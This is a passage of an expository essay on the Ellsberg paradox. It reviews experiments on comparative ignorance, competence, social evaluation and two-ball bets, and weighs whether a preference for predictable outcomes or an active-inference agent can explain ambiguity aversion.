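| Active inference, preferences over outcomes, mix as hidden state | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Unknown |
| Active inference, outcomes as directly observed states | Known bet | Seven prizes | Random symbol | Indifferent |
| Active inference, preferences over hidden states | Depends on the choice of states | Depends on the choice of states | Star, if the machine is the state | Depends on preferences about the mix |

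## Ellsberg bets: the effect of comparison and competence

Psychologists have found that the value people place on a bet can depend a good deal on how well they know the subject and on which other bets are offered. Neither matters in the maxmin and smooth models, where a bet's value depends on its prizes and on what the person believes about its odds. Most of the psychologists' experiments changed what people knew, or what they compared the bet with, and kept the chance of winning the same. Outcome entropy depends only on that chance, so the results also help test whether a preference for predictable outcomes could explain Ellsberg's choice.

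### Betting on one's own judgment

In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) found that people often prefer a bet on their own opinion to a lottery they think is equally likely to win. If people disliked unknown odds in general, they would prefer the lottery, because its odds are known exactly.

In their opening experiment, 55 students answered four-option multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. They then chose between betting that their answer was right and playing a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. When they were at most 50% sure, the paid students bet on their answers 29% of the time and the unpaid students 22%. When they were at least 75% sure, these figures rose to 55% and 69%. In a repeat of the experiment, 70% of choices at 75% confidence still favoured the answer, even though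 the lottery was 6% more likely to win.

People tend to be more confident about subjects they know, so this result could reflect either confidence or knowledge. To separate them, Heath and Tversky asked 108 students open-ended questions, such as which team would win the next Super Bowl, on which even a well-informed guess would probably be wrong. When students gave their prediction less than a 50% chance of being right, they preferred betting on it to the matched lottery 61% of the time if they rated their knowledge as high and 36% if they rated it as low.

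The clearest test used 23 students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. Each ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning, one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on a lottery. Students preferred to bet on their strong subject, which had an average rank of 1.64, against 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weak subject. Ambiguity aversion could explain why the lottery beat the weak subject, but not why it lost to the strong one, where the exact odds were also unknown.

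Heath and Tversky's competence hypothesis is that people prefer to bet where they feel knowledgeable. They attribute this mainly to credit and blame. A football expert can take credit for a win and blame a loss on an upset, whereas a novice who wins seems lucky and one who loses seems ignorant. Lotteries fall between the two because people attribute both wins and losses to chance. On this view, people dislike betting on the unknown urn because its mix is something they could have known but don't.

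A pricing experiment measured the effect without asking anyone for a probability. Sixty-eight students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some statements were about familiar matters, such as whether New York and San Francisco are more than 2,500 miles apart by air, and others were about unfamiliar ones, such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. Different students priced each statement and its opposite, so averaging the two prices cancels out any belief that one side is more likely. The average price was $7.12 for familiar matters and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones, a premium of nearly 20%. The price of a coin toss for the same prize was $7.

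A preference for predictability does not easily explain these results. The bets in each comparison had the same stated chance of winning, and therefore the same outcome entropy in the bettor's own forecast. If predictability is instead measured by forecast accuracy, the results go against such a preference. In the experiment with the 23 students, they liked bets on their strong subject best but forecast them least accurately, because they were most overconfident about what they knew best. Those bets would have won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for bets on the weak subject and 69% for the lottery.

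Heath and Tversky also asked students to bet against their own answers, and here the lottery was the favourite: only 40.5% of choices went to the judgment bet. Yet the outcome is equally predictable on either side of a question. For an answer held with 65% confidence, a bet on it and a bet against it both have 0.93 bits of outcome entropy. (Students may simply have found it awkward to bet on "one of the other three answers", as Heath and Tversky acknowledge.)

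Competence does not fully replace ambiguity aversion. Bets on ability usually differ from lotteries in several ways, including how much control people have and where the uncertainty comes from. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) separated these factors in three experiments and found distinct effects of competence and ambiguity. Participants preferred a pure chance bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet on their ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubts about their ability.

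### Two bags of chips

If feeling ignorant makes a bet unattractive, people should like the bet less when something reminds them of their ignorance. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) proposed that people are reminded when they compare how little they know about one bet with how much they know about another, or with how much somebody else knows. Without such a comparison, Fox and Tversky argued, people mostly estimate the chance of winning and pay little attention to how well they know it.

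Their first study tested this on 141 Stanford undergraduates. Bag A held 50 red and 50 black poker chips, and Bag B held 100 red and black chips in an unknown mix. The students stated the most they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if a chip of a given colour came out. One group priced a ticket for each bag, a second group priced only Bag A and a third only Bag B. Students who saw both bags would pay $24.34 on average for the known one and $14.85 for the unknown one, a gap of $9.49. In the groups that saw a single bag, the averages were $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one, so the gap disappeared and, if anything, reversed.

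Comparison raised the price of the known bag by $6.40 and lowered the price of the unknown bag by $3.57, so most of the gap came from the known bag looking better next to the unknown one. A theory in which people merely mark down bets with unknown odds would have predicted a change only in the unknown bag's price.

The prizes in this study were hypothetical, but a second study with real money had similar results, according to *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* (Dolan and Jones, 2002), which reviews the series and then reports its own test of the idea. The third study used a bag of ten white balls and twenty that were red or blue in an unknown mix. Students priced tickets that paid $50 if a ball drawn from the bag was the right color. The chance of winning was exactly one-third for the ticket on white and two-thirds for the one on "red or blue", but it could be anywhere from zero to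 two-thirds for red and from one-third to one for "blue or white". One group priced all four tickets, and the others priced only the two with known odds or only the two with unknown odds. Fox and Tversky expected some aversion to unknown odds even in the separate groups, because the description of the bag mentions both known and unknown numbers. The gap in price between known and unknown odds was again larger when people priced all four tickets, particularly for the tickets more likely to win.

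The next studies replaced the bags with natural events, such as the temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul. Californian students valued bets on the familiar city more highly when they priced bets on both cities, but barely more highly when they priced bets on only one. The last study introduced a comparison with better-informed people instead of a better-known bet. Students were less willing to bet on their own prediction about a share price if they read that economics graduate students and professional analysts were answering the same question, even though the share was the same.

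### Attempts to make the gap disappear again

Later experimenters agree much less about what happens when people see only one bet. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that the gap was smaller in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, as Fox and Tversky would predict, but did not disappear. They call the complete disappearance of the gap fragile. In one of their studies, each person priced a single gamble without knowing about the others, and people still priced the gambles with unknown odds significantly lower.

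Dolan and Jones found no support for comparative ignorance in any form. They asked 93 students at the University of Newcastle to price bets that paid £10 if a blue ball was drawn from a bag of 100. In the bets with known odds, the number of blue balls ranged from 5 to 95. Each of these bets was paired with an ambiguous one centred on the same number, so 80 was paired with "between 60 and 100". One group priced both kinds side by side, and two other groups priced one kind each. At the end, each student played one bet for real, or received a random sum instead if it was at least the price they had named for that bet.

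To cancel out beliefs about blue and green, Dolan and Jones added the prices of opposite bets, such as those with 80% and 20% chances of winning. For that pair, the median total was £0.70 lower with unknown odds than with known odds when people saw both kinds of bet, and £1.55 lower when they saw only one. The hypothesis predicts a larger difference when people see both. With about 30 people per group and widely scattered prices, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of comparison, but it probably would not have missed one as large as Fox and Tversky's.

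Dolan and Jones suggest that the effect of comparison depends on whether people know that other kinds of bet exist. In Fox and Tversky's study with 30 balls, everybody could see that the bag allowed bets with known and unknown odds, and the effect appeared. But at Newcastle, where the separate groups knew nothing of each other's bets, there was no such effect. This explanation doesn't fit the study with two bags, where the gap vanished even though the groups that priced one bag had no obvious reason to think of the other.

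The Newcastle display offers another explanation. The computer drew each ambiguous bag as a black area for the blue balls, a grey area for the green ones and a white area for the unknown remainder. In many of the bets, people who saw only ambiguous bags were looking at known and unknown balls side by side, and could feel ignorant without seeing a second bag. This would reconcile the result with the hypothesis, but it would also make the hypothesis harder to test. Fox and Tversky acknowledged that people who see only the unknown bag may think of a 50/50 bag unprompted. If so, aversion in separate evaluation counts against the hypothesis only if experimenters check what people were comparing.

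Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005) found the largest gap in separate evaluation, in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*. They gave questionnaires to 97 philosophy students at Carnegie Mellon University, using nearly the same two bags as Fox and Tversky and a hypothetical prize of $55. Each student's first question was about only one bag. In one pair of groups, students offered an average of $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42 for the unknown one. In another pair, which answered a slightly different questionnaire, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40. Excluding students who had contradicted themselves made little difference.

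The table lists these prices with the others. Dolan and Jones's figures are medians for two opposite bets added together, and the rest are averages for one bet.

| Experiment | Evaluation | Known odds | Unknown odds | Unknown as a share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Tversky, $100 prize | Joint | $24.34 | $14.85 | 61% |
| Fox and Tversky, $100 prize | Separate | $17.94 | $18.42 | 103% |
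| Dolan and Jones, 80% and 20% chances of £10 | Joint | £10.00 | £9.30 | 93% |
| Dolan and Jones, 80% and 20% chances of £10 | Separate | £8.45 | £6.90 | 82% |
| Dolan and Jones, 90% and 10% chances of £10 | Joint | £10.00 | £9.00 | 90% |
| Dolan and Jones, 90% and 10% chances of £10 | Separate | £9.50 | £8.00 | 84% |
| Arlo-Costa and Helzner, $55 prize, first pair of groups | Separate | $15.33 | $5.42 | 35% |
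| Arlo-Costa and Helzner, $55 prize, second pair | Separate | $13.65 | $6.40 | 47% |

Arlo-Costa and Helzner assigned whole classes to each questionnaire, so differences between classes could explain some of their gap. Those differences would have to be remarkably large to explain all of it both times. Their data are evidence against the claim that the gap disappears when people evaluate the bags separately. But no group priced both bags from the start, so the data provide little evidence about whether comparison enlarges the gap.

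The strong form of the hypothesis, in which comparison produces all of the aversion, therefore looks wrong. The weaker form, in which comparison adds to an existing aversion, has better support. Fox and Tversky's and Chow and Sarin's results fit it, and *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* also reports support for comparative ignorance in market outcomes. Dolan and Jones's results still count against the weaker form. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, have since narrowed the idea to ignorance about things that people see as knowable.

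### Other people

People who don't object to unknown odds as such could still avoid the unknown urn because they worry that they will look foolish if they lose, or that somebody else knows the mix.

In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) tested several explanations against each other. People avoided the container with unknown contents more if they expected others to see those contents afterwards. Heath and Tversky cite this finding in support of their account of credit and blame. But leaving out the public reveal does not remove the fear of being judged if an experimenter still watches the person win or lose.

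Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker avoided this problem in 2008 by using two films on DVD as the prizes, so that each draw led to one film or the other. If only the participant knew which film they preferred, nobody else could tell whether they had won or lost. The aversion to unknown odds then disappeared, but it was present when participants had to reveal their preference first. This is strong evidence that fear of negative evaluation contributes to the effect, although a choice between two cheap films may not make people as cautious as a cash prize would.

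Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, examines the effect of a better-informed party. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, the participant doesn't know the odds but somebody else does, and avoiding a bet against a person who knows more is usually sensible. When Chen removed this difference in information but left the odds unknown, participants preferred the ambiguous bet.

Removing a reason to avoid the ambiguous bet should only make people indifferent to it. To prefer it, they also need some reason to like it. That reason could be curiosity about the odds, which would fit the active-inference agent that chooses the unknown urn for its information gain, but the reversal alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The usual aversion also doesn't require an informed opponent. At Newcastle, a die roll settled the mix in the ambiguous bags after people had named their prices, and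 they still priced those bags lower. However, the experimenters knew the two mixes between which the die would choose, and the participants may have suspected that somebody knew more than they did.

The social explanations and comparative ignorance overlap. Telling people about professional analysts makes them feel ignorant and also gives them someone to look foolish in front of. The question in Fox and Tversky's two-bag study doesn't mention any such experts, so social worries explain its result less directly. But a student who prices both bags may still expect the experimenter to notice if they overpay for the bad one.

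### How strong is the aversion?

Prices in the table run from about a third of the known bet's value to slightly more than all of it. Different degrees of ambiguity explain some disagreements in this literature. *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* (2024) points out that natural gambles provide varying amounts of statistical evidence about the odds, so it is unsurprising that only some studies detect aversion. But Fox and Tversky, like Arlo-Costa and Helzner, used an unknown bag of 100 chips and gave no information about the mix. Separate groups valued it at 103% of the known bag in Fox and Tversky's study and at 35% to 47% in Arlo-Costa and Helzner's. Something other than the odds must have differed, whether the students, the questionnaire or the classes.

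Even where people are clearly averse to unknown odds, their caution about known risks can be stronger. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 on average. Students who saw both of Fox and Tversky's bags valued the bet at $25.66 less than that when they knew the odds, and at a further $9.49 less when they didn't.

Prices are an indirect measure of ambiguity aversion, since people are not very good at pricing gambles. Dolan and Jones found that people who started with the unlikely bets and worked up to the likely ones named higher prices than those who worked down, in 27 of 32 comparisons. In 14 of these the difference was £1 or more, on a bet that could pay only £10. This is about as large as the effect of ambiguity they were trying to detect.

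In 2012, Ken Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve adjusted the odds instead of using prices. They used the three-colour version of Ellsberg's bet, in which a third of the cards or balls are red and the rest are black or white in an unknown mix. They varied the proportion of red until a participant was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, then did the same for a bet on red or white against a bet on black or white. Somebody who treats black and white as equally likely is indifferent in both cases when a third are red. An ambiguity-averse person will accept fewer red cards in the first comparison, because the odds of red are known, but needs more than a third to be red in the second, because the odds of black or white are known. The experimenters expected this pattern, but the rule of treating black and white as equally likely predicted choices better than the rival theories,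 and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect.

Experimenters who ask for many choices often pay for one of them at random, which can also hide ambiguity aversion. This may work like Raiffa's coin toss, because a bet on red in one question and on black in another hedges against the mix of the urn. An ambiguity-averse person who sees the questions as a package could then choose the unknown urn throughout. *Randomize at your own Risk* tested this with more than 400 people, including a control group that made only one choice and so could not hedge. The ambiguous bets paid slightly more than the known ones, so anyone who chose a known bet gave up a slightly larger payoff and could not have been merely indifferent between the two.

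A single figure for the strength of ambiguity aversion would therefore be misleading. People fairly consistently prefer a known 50/50 bet to an unknown one when they compare the two, but the strength of that preference varies.

### Can predictability explain the shift?

In Fox and Tversky's two-bag study, the bags contained the same chips whether students evaluated them together or separately. As with Ellsberg's urns, both bags have 1 bit of outcome entropy under symmetric beliefs. A penalty on entropy therefore would not explain why students were willing to pay $9.49 more on average for the bag with known odds when they evaluated both, or why this gap disappeared when they evaluated only one.

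A change in w, the charge per bit, can't explain this result. If comparison makes people dislike unpredictability more, w goes up, but it is still the same for both bags. A change in w could therefore only move both prices in the same direction, and in the experiment they moved in opposite directions.

Answers to Arlo-Costa and Helzner's later questions support the same point within individuals. After pricing their first bag, students priced bets in which chance would decide which bag the chip came from. Those who began with the known bag then priced bets with a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of using the unknown one. By the last question, their average price had fallen to 44% of its starting level in one group and 53% in the other. The groups that went from the unknown bag towards the known one raised their prices, to 2.46 and 1.49 times the starting level, so fatigue doesn't explain the fall.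 With symmetric beliefs, each of these bets has a 50% chance of winning and 1 bit of outcome entropy.

Comparison with a known bag cannot make a person's forecast for the unknown bag less certain if the unknown bag already seems like an even chance, because an even chance is as unpredictable as a bet can be. A defender of predictability could reply that the right measure is how predictable a bet feels, not its entropy, and that the unknown bag might feel harder to forecast next to a known bag than it does alone. This is reasonable as psychology, but most of the gap came from the known bag. To explain that, the known bag would have to feel more predictable next to the unknown one, although students in both conditions knew that its odds were exactly even.

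An unpublished study by Parayre and Kahneman, described by Heath and Tversky, provides some evidence on people's forecasts. People compared a box in which half the balls were of the winning colour with one in which the proportion could be anything from none to all. They judged how likely each was to produce a winner, using lengths instead of numbers. There was no significant difference between the boxes: 38% of people judged the known box more likely to win, 22% the unknown one, and the rest judged them equal. But the preference for betting on the known box was much stronger than any difference in judged likelihood. When another group chose which box to bet on for $100, 60% took the known box and 26% the unknown one.

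When the odds were lopsided, ambiguity did shift people's estimates towards the middle, where outcomes are harder to predict. People rated a chance somewhere between 0 and 10% as more likely than a chance of exactly 5%, and one between 80% and 100% as less likely than exactly 90%. If an experiment uses such odds and doesn't ask for people's forecasts, a change in belief can therefore look like a dislike of ambiguity, or of unpredictability.

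Parayre and Kahneman asked about likelihood, though, and a person can consider two bets equally likely to win while feeling less able to predict the outcome of one of them. Testing the reply would require measuring that feeling directly. People in the joint and separate conditions would state the probability of each colour, rate how well they could predict the next chip, and then name a price. Paying for accurate forecasts, as Heath and Tversky did with their 23 students, would encourage honest probabilities, but it could not verify the ratings. For the reply to hold, the ratings of the two bags would have to be further apart when people see both bags than when they see only one, and prices would have to vary with the ratings across people.

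Even that pattern would be ambiguous about prediction in the everyday sense if people used "I can't predict this" to mean "I don't know the mix". Participants would need to rate how well they know the contents of the bag separately from how well they can predict the chip. Golman and colleagues argue that comparison draws attention to the question of what is in the bag, which is a reason to expect the rating of knowledge to explain the prices. If it did, and the rating of predictability added nothing, the reply would fail. None of the experiments described here collected both ratings.

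## Bets that change what can be known

Experimenters can also change the bet itself by adding or removing chance. If people dislike unpredictable outcomes, they should prefer the version with less chance. But if they dislike betting on facts they could know but don't, added chance may appeal to them, because the result then depends less on those facts.

### Chance as a hedge against ignorance

Fox and colleagues make the second prediction. They argue that people dislike betting when they feel ignorant, but only to the extent that they see the uncertainty as epistemic. Like Heath and Tversky, they attribute this to credit and blame, so an element of luck makes a bet more appealing by excusing a loss. They cite an experiment by Chow and Sarin in which people bet on which of two apples contained more seeds. People would pay more for the bet before the apples were cut open than after someone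 had counted the seeds, although the bettor knew equally little either way.

In the first study by Fox and colleagues, 200 people compared three hypothetical bets worth $100. In each, the player named a colour, red or black. The first two bets were Ellsberg's usual pair, in which the player won if one chip drawn from a bag was the named colour. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 101 in an unknown mix. In the third bet, the player emptied a bag of the unknown kind and won if most of the chips were the named colour. The contents of the bag already settle this last bet, so chance plays no part in it.

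With symmetric beliefs, all three bets have a 50% chance of winning and 1 bit of outcome entropy. They differ in residual noise, which the table gives assuming every mix is equally likely. The last column applies the smooth model, with the square-root φ used earlier, to a $20 prize.

| Bet | Outcome entropy | Residual noise | Value in the smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip from the 50/50 bag | 1 bit | 1 bit | $10.00 |
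| One chip from the unknown bag | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | $8.89 |
| Majority colour of the unknown bag | 1 bit | 0 bits | $5.00 |

An agent that cares only about outcome entropy is indifferent between the three bets. The active-inference agent that treats the mix as a hidden state ranks the majority bet first, because it has no residual noise, and the 50/50 bag last. By contrast, 71% of participants preferred the 50/50 bag to a draw from the unknown bag, and 70% preferred it to the majority bet. Of the 113 people who preferred it in both comparisons, 65% also preferred the draw to the majority bet. The most common ranking, which 37% of all participants gave, was the 50/50 bag first, the draw second and the majority bet last, in order from most residual noise to least.

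A second study repeated this with 567 German business students who could win a €50 gift card. It found the same pattern, but weaker, with 56% of the ambiguity-averse students preferring the draw to the majority bet. Another 108 students preferred both unknown bets to the known one, and 64% of these put the majority bet first. This last group, 12% of the sample, ranked the bets as the active-inference agent does.

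These two studies are a problem for theories that explain ambiguity aversion as a dislike of bets with two stages. Drawing from the unknown bag has two stages, an unknown mix and then a random chip, while the majority bet has only the first. The studies are less of a problem for the smooth model. Each possible mix makes the majority bet either a certain win or a certain loss, so its winning chances are spread as widely as possible. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the model can produce the ranking.

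In the third study, about two weeks before a football match between Cologne and Augsburg, 721 residents of Münster chose between a €100 bet that bookmakers currently favoured Cologne and a €100 bet that Cologne would win. They then chose between the two opposite bets. Someone with a single probability for each event should pick the bookmakers once and the match once, unless the two seem equally likely, and 42% did. Of the others, 68% bet on the match both times and 32% on the bookmakers both times. Anyone could look up the bookmakers' favourite, whereas the match also depended on luck. Betting on the match both times was most common among people who rated their knowledge lowest (45%) and least common among the 20 who rated it highest (25%). It is less clear which bet was more predictable. Luck makes a match harder to forecast, but because a draw is possible, a Cologne win is less likely than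 not for someone who knows nothing about the teams, which makes it slightly easier to forecast than an even bet.

The fourth study is much clearer on this point. Fox and colleagues asked 132 students on a course in rational decision-making which of two German states was larger. The students could then win €100 if they were right, or take a 90% chance of €100 if they were right and a 10% chance if they were wrong. A student with confidence c in the answer wins the second bet with probability

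0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

which is lower than c whenever c is above ½. At 80% confidence, the added chance lowers the probability of winning to 74% and raises outcome entropy from 0.72 to 0.83 bits. Even so, 46% of the students took the second bet, including 55% of those with a hard question and 36% of those with an easy one. A dislike of unpredictable outcomes would have pushed them towards the first bet, as would ordinary risk aversion.

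Some of these students gave up nothing, because the two bets are equally good for someone who is 50% confident, and mainly the less confident students chose the added chance. Students with the hard question were 65% confident on average, and at that level the second bet lowers the chance of winning by only three percentage points. So the experiment shows that people will accept a less predictable bet, but most of those who did probably gave up little or nothing.

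The last two studies varied how chance entered the bet while keeping the odds the same. People answered whether the Amazon or the Nile is longer, and could then bet on their answer with or without added chance. In one study, which used a die, 46% took the bet with the die if the experimenter was going to roll it afterwards, compared with 30% if the experimenter had already rolled it and kept the result hidden. This fits the idea that a past roll seems more like a knowable fact. But only 149 of the 500 recruits passed the strict inclusion checks, and the difference was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.055).

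The other study had a larger effect. Its 404 participants saw one of two descriptions of the same bet. Among those told they had a 90% chance of winning with a right answer and a 10% chance with a wrong one, 47% chose the bet. Only 8% did among those told there was a 10% chance of their answer being switched. The odds and outcome entropy are identical, so neither a predictability preference nor the smooth model can explain the difference. Fox and colleagues think the second description makes chance look like part of the answer, so it no longer feels like a hedge. The second description may also make a bad deal easier to spot. Few people would want their answer randomly switched to one they thought was wrong, but a 10% chance of winning with a wrong answer sounds like compensation for a mistake.

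### The two-ball bet

In most of these bets, the options were equally predictable or nearly so. A bet on two balls can make the unknown urn both more lucrative and more predictable. The player draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the colours match. If a proportion p of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

The squared term is never negative, so an evenly mixed urn is the worst possible one, with a winning chance of exactly ½. A 60/40 urn wins 52% of the time, and an urn with only one colour always wins. If every mix is equally likely, the average chance is

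∫₀¹ [ p² + (1 − p)² ] dp = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

and outcome entropy is 0.92 bits, against 1 bit for the 50/50 urn. Best-guess accuracy is also higher, at 67% instead of 50%.

Standard ambiguity aversion gives no reason to avoid this unknown urn. A maxmin chooser judges it by its worst possible mix, which is as good as the known urn. In the smooth model, every candidate mix gives at least a ½ chance of winning, so the unknown urn is at least as good as the known one, however concave φ is.

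Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested the bet on a US sample that was representative in age and gender. They recruited 880 people, of whom 708 passed their attention and consistency checks. The prize was $3. Participants priced each bet by choosing between it and sure amounts from $0 to $3, rather than choosing directly between the urns. They priced the main bets twice.

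The table gives their average prices. Where the mix is uncertain, the chances and entropies assume that every possible mix is equally likely.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Outcome entropy | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, 50/50 urn, player names the colour | 50% | 1 bit | $1.18 |
| Two balls, 50/50 urn | 50% | 1 bit | $1.10 |
| Two balls, unknown urn | 67% | 0.92 bits | $1.01 |
| Two balls, urn with 40 to 60 red out of 100 | 51% | 1 bit | $0.99 |
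| Two balls, urn with 60 to 100 red | 71% | 0.87 bits | $1.32 |
| Two balls, urn with 95 to 100 red | 95% | 0.28 bits | $2.08 |

The paper's abstract reports that 55% of people preferred a known bet to a better but less understood one, while its introduction gives 45%. The figures come from different comparisons. In the first, 54.9% priced the one-ball known bet above the two-ball unknown bet. In the second, 44.6% priced the two-ball known bet above the two-ball unknown bet. The second comparison changes only the urn, so 45% is the better measure of how many people turn down the unknown urn's advantages. The average prices in the first comparison differ by 17.1 cents, but half of that gap comes from the number of balls rather than the urn.

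Even the 45% includes some people who were indifferent and happened to name a slightly higher price for the known urn, so the average gap of 8.6 cents is more informative. The gap is far too large to be random noise (t = 7.4), and noise would not favour one urn.

An earlier experiment by Chun-Lei Yang and Lan Yao removed the difference in expected payoff, as Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) describe in a previous version of their paper. Players drew two balls with replacement, winning 50 yuan if the first was red and another 50 yuan if the second was white. The expected payoff is 50 yuan whatever the mix. From a 50/50 urn, the payoff is 0, 50 or 100 yuan with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼. If every mix of the unknown urn is equally likely, these chances become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Entropy falls from 1.5 bits to 1.25, and variance falls by a third. With equal expected payoffs, a predictability preference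 and risk aversion both favour the unknown urn, yet up to 45% of the risk-averse participants are reported to have violated monotonicity, the principle that an option at least as good under every mix should be at least as good overall. (Jabarian and Lazarus write that these people chose the unknown urn, but only choosing the known one would violate the principle.)

### Did people understand the two-ball bet?

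Someone who gets the odds wrong could reject the unknown urn without disliking ambiguity. The most obvious mistake is to think that a lopsided urn is less likely to produce a match. Jabarian and Lazarus checked for this by giving 179 people the last three bets in the table, which put limits on the number of red balls. Prices rose with the chance of winning, and 147 of the 179 ranked the three bets correctly, counting ties.

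The gap between the one-ball known bet and the two-ball unknown bet was no smaller for the same group than for everybody else, so thinking about lopsided urns did not seem to change their minds. But this comparison is fairly weak, because only half the group saw the bets with limits first, which dilutes any effect. Given the margin of error, those questions could still have cut the 17-cent gap by about 11 cents for the people who saw them first.

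The 179 people also made a subtler mistake in pricing the completely unknown urn at 97 cents, about the same as an urn with 40 to 60 red balls. They evidently knew that a lopsided urn was worth more when the experimenters told them which colour was more common, but they didn't price in the chance that the unknown urn was lopsided. They may have reasoned that red and blue were equally likely and treated the urn as a 50/50 one, which is correct for a bet on one ball but not for a bet on two.

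Another check supports this explanation. Jabarian and Lazarus asked 192 people to price a bet in which each ball came from a different unknown urn. If the experimenters fill the two urns independently and favour neither colour, the balls match half the time. An unknown urn improves those odds only when both balls come from the same mix, but people priced the same-urn bet less than 2 cents higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabarian and Lazarus therefore could not rule out that participants believed somebody refilled the urn between draws.

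They argue that this belief would not be enough to explain the preference for the known urn, since the chance of a match would still be at least half. That holds for someone who assigns a single probability to each mix. But a maxmin chooser could worry that the first ball comes from an urn that is 40% red and the second from one that is 60% red, in which case the balls would match only 48% of the time. The ordinary models of ambiguity aversion would then explain the result.

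They did find evidence that participants did not suspect somebody of rigging the unknown urn after seeing the first ball. Participants priced the two orders about the same, although such a person could lower their chance of winning only when the second ball came from the unknown urn. Both mixed bets have a 50% chance of winning, because a ball from the 50/50 urn matches any colour half the time. Participants still priced them below two draws from the 50/50 urn, so they either didn't notice that the chance was 50% or disliked any draw from an unknown urn.

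Bets on three matching balls suggest that many participants were not calculating at all. The known urn wins a quarter of the time and is worth 75 cents on average, yet people priced it at 98 cents. They priced the unknown urn at 91 cents, although it wins half the time if every mix is equally likely. (Here the known urn does have lower outcome entropy, 0.81 bits against 1, but only because it loses so reliably.)

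Christoph Kuzmics, Brian Rogers and Xiannong Zhang took a more direct approach by explaining the odds. In their experiment, a known bet won 49% of the time, while people could get a 50% chance from the unknown urn by tossing a coin to pick their colour, as Raiffa proposed. Jabarian and Lazarus report that 48.1% of people still chose the known bet after seeing some draws. Some participants watched two videos, one explaining the advantage of the coin toss and the other arguing that nobody could work out the chance once they had picked a colour. The videos made people less likely to choose the known bet when the experimenters offered to toss the coin, but more likely to choose it when they had to imagine the toss. Kuzmics and colleagues blame poor understanding, whereas Jabarian and Lazarus suspect that the videos hinted at what the experimenters wanted.

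The two-ball bet is therefore strong evidence that people pass up a more predictable outcome, but not that they do so knowingly. This limitation matters less for choosing between the two explanations. People who understood the odds saw that the unknown urn was more predictable, and people who took it for a 50/50 urn saw no difference. In either case, a preference for predictable outcomes would give them no reason to pay more for the known urn.

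### Known odds in two stages

A compound lottery settles a bet in stages, with known odds at each stage. For example, a computer might choose the number of red balls in an urn, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, before the player bets on the colour of one ball. Combining the stages gives an even chance of winning, so the bet involves risk but no ambiguity.

*Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn* (Chew, Miao and Zhong, 2023) describes a 2007 experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy that compared people's attitudes to such lotteries and to Ellsberg's unknown urn. The two attitudes were closely linked. People who valued the compound lottery like a simple 50/50 bet also tended to be indifferent to ambiguity. Halevy concluded that a failure to combine the stages underlies Ellsberg's result.

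Outcome entropy cannot explain a dislike of compound lotteries, because it is 1 bit for both the compound and the simple bet. Residual noise is a worse explanation, because it implies a preference for them. In the example with the computer, the compound lottery has about 0.72 bits of residual noise, the same as an unknown urn when every mix seems equally likely. The active-inference agent would therefore like the compound lottery and the unknown urn equally, and prefer both to the simple 50/50 bet.

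If people treated ambiguity as another compound lottery, they would also value these two bets equally. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* by separating ordinary risk, model ambiguity and model misspecification. Model ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several listed probability models is right, and model misspecification is the possibility that none of them is. For instance, when experts disagree about the chance of a fire, we may not know which one to believe, and they may all be wrong.

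In the experiment, 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy priced bets on the colour of a card, with a prize of €20. For the compound lottery, the deck was equally likely to be 25% or 75% black. For model ambiguity, the deck was also either 25% or 75% black, but the odds of each were unknown. For misspecification, the deck came from a pile in which at least half the decks were of these two kinds and the rest could have any mix. The students also priced versions with decks that were 0% or 100% black. Nobody in the room knew more about the decks than the instructions revealed, which should have kept students from worrying that the experimenter was better informed.

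Students gave up an average of 8.4% of the expected payoff, or €0.84, to avoid model ambiguity when the alternative was a compound lottery with the same possible decks. They gave up another 5.3%, or €0.53, to avoid misspecification. The first figure is more useful here because the ambiguous bet and the compound lottery differ only in whether the odds of getting each deck are known. Both have two stages and, under symmetric beliefs, the same outcome entropy and residual noise.

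The maxmin and smooth models can explain the first figure but have no place for the third layer, because they assume that the true model is on the list. Aydogan and colleagues discuss a rule by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues that does allow for it:

V(f) = min, over all probability models p, of { E[u(f) | p] + c(p) }

The penalty c(p) is zero for models on the list and grows with a model's distance from it. Suppose the listed decks are 25% and 75% black, and the penalty is half the distance to the nearer one. For a bet on black, the worst listed deck gives a winning chance of 0.25. A deck with no black cards gives a chance of 0 plus a penalty of 0.125, so the value of the bet falls to 0.125. If the penalty on unlisted decks were infinite, the value would stay at 0.25.

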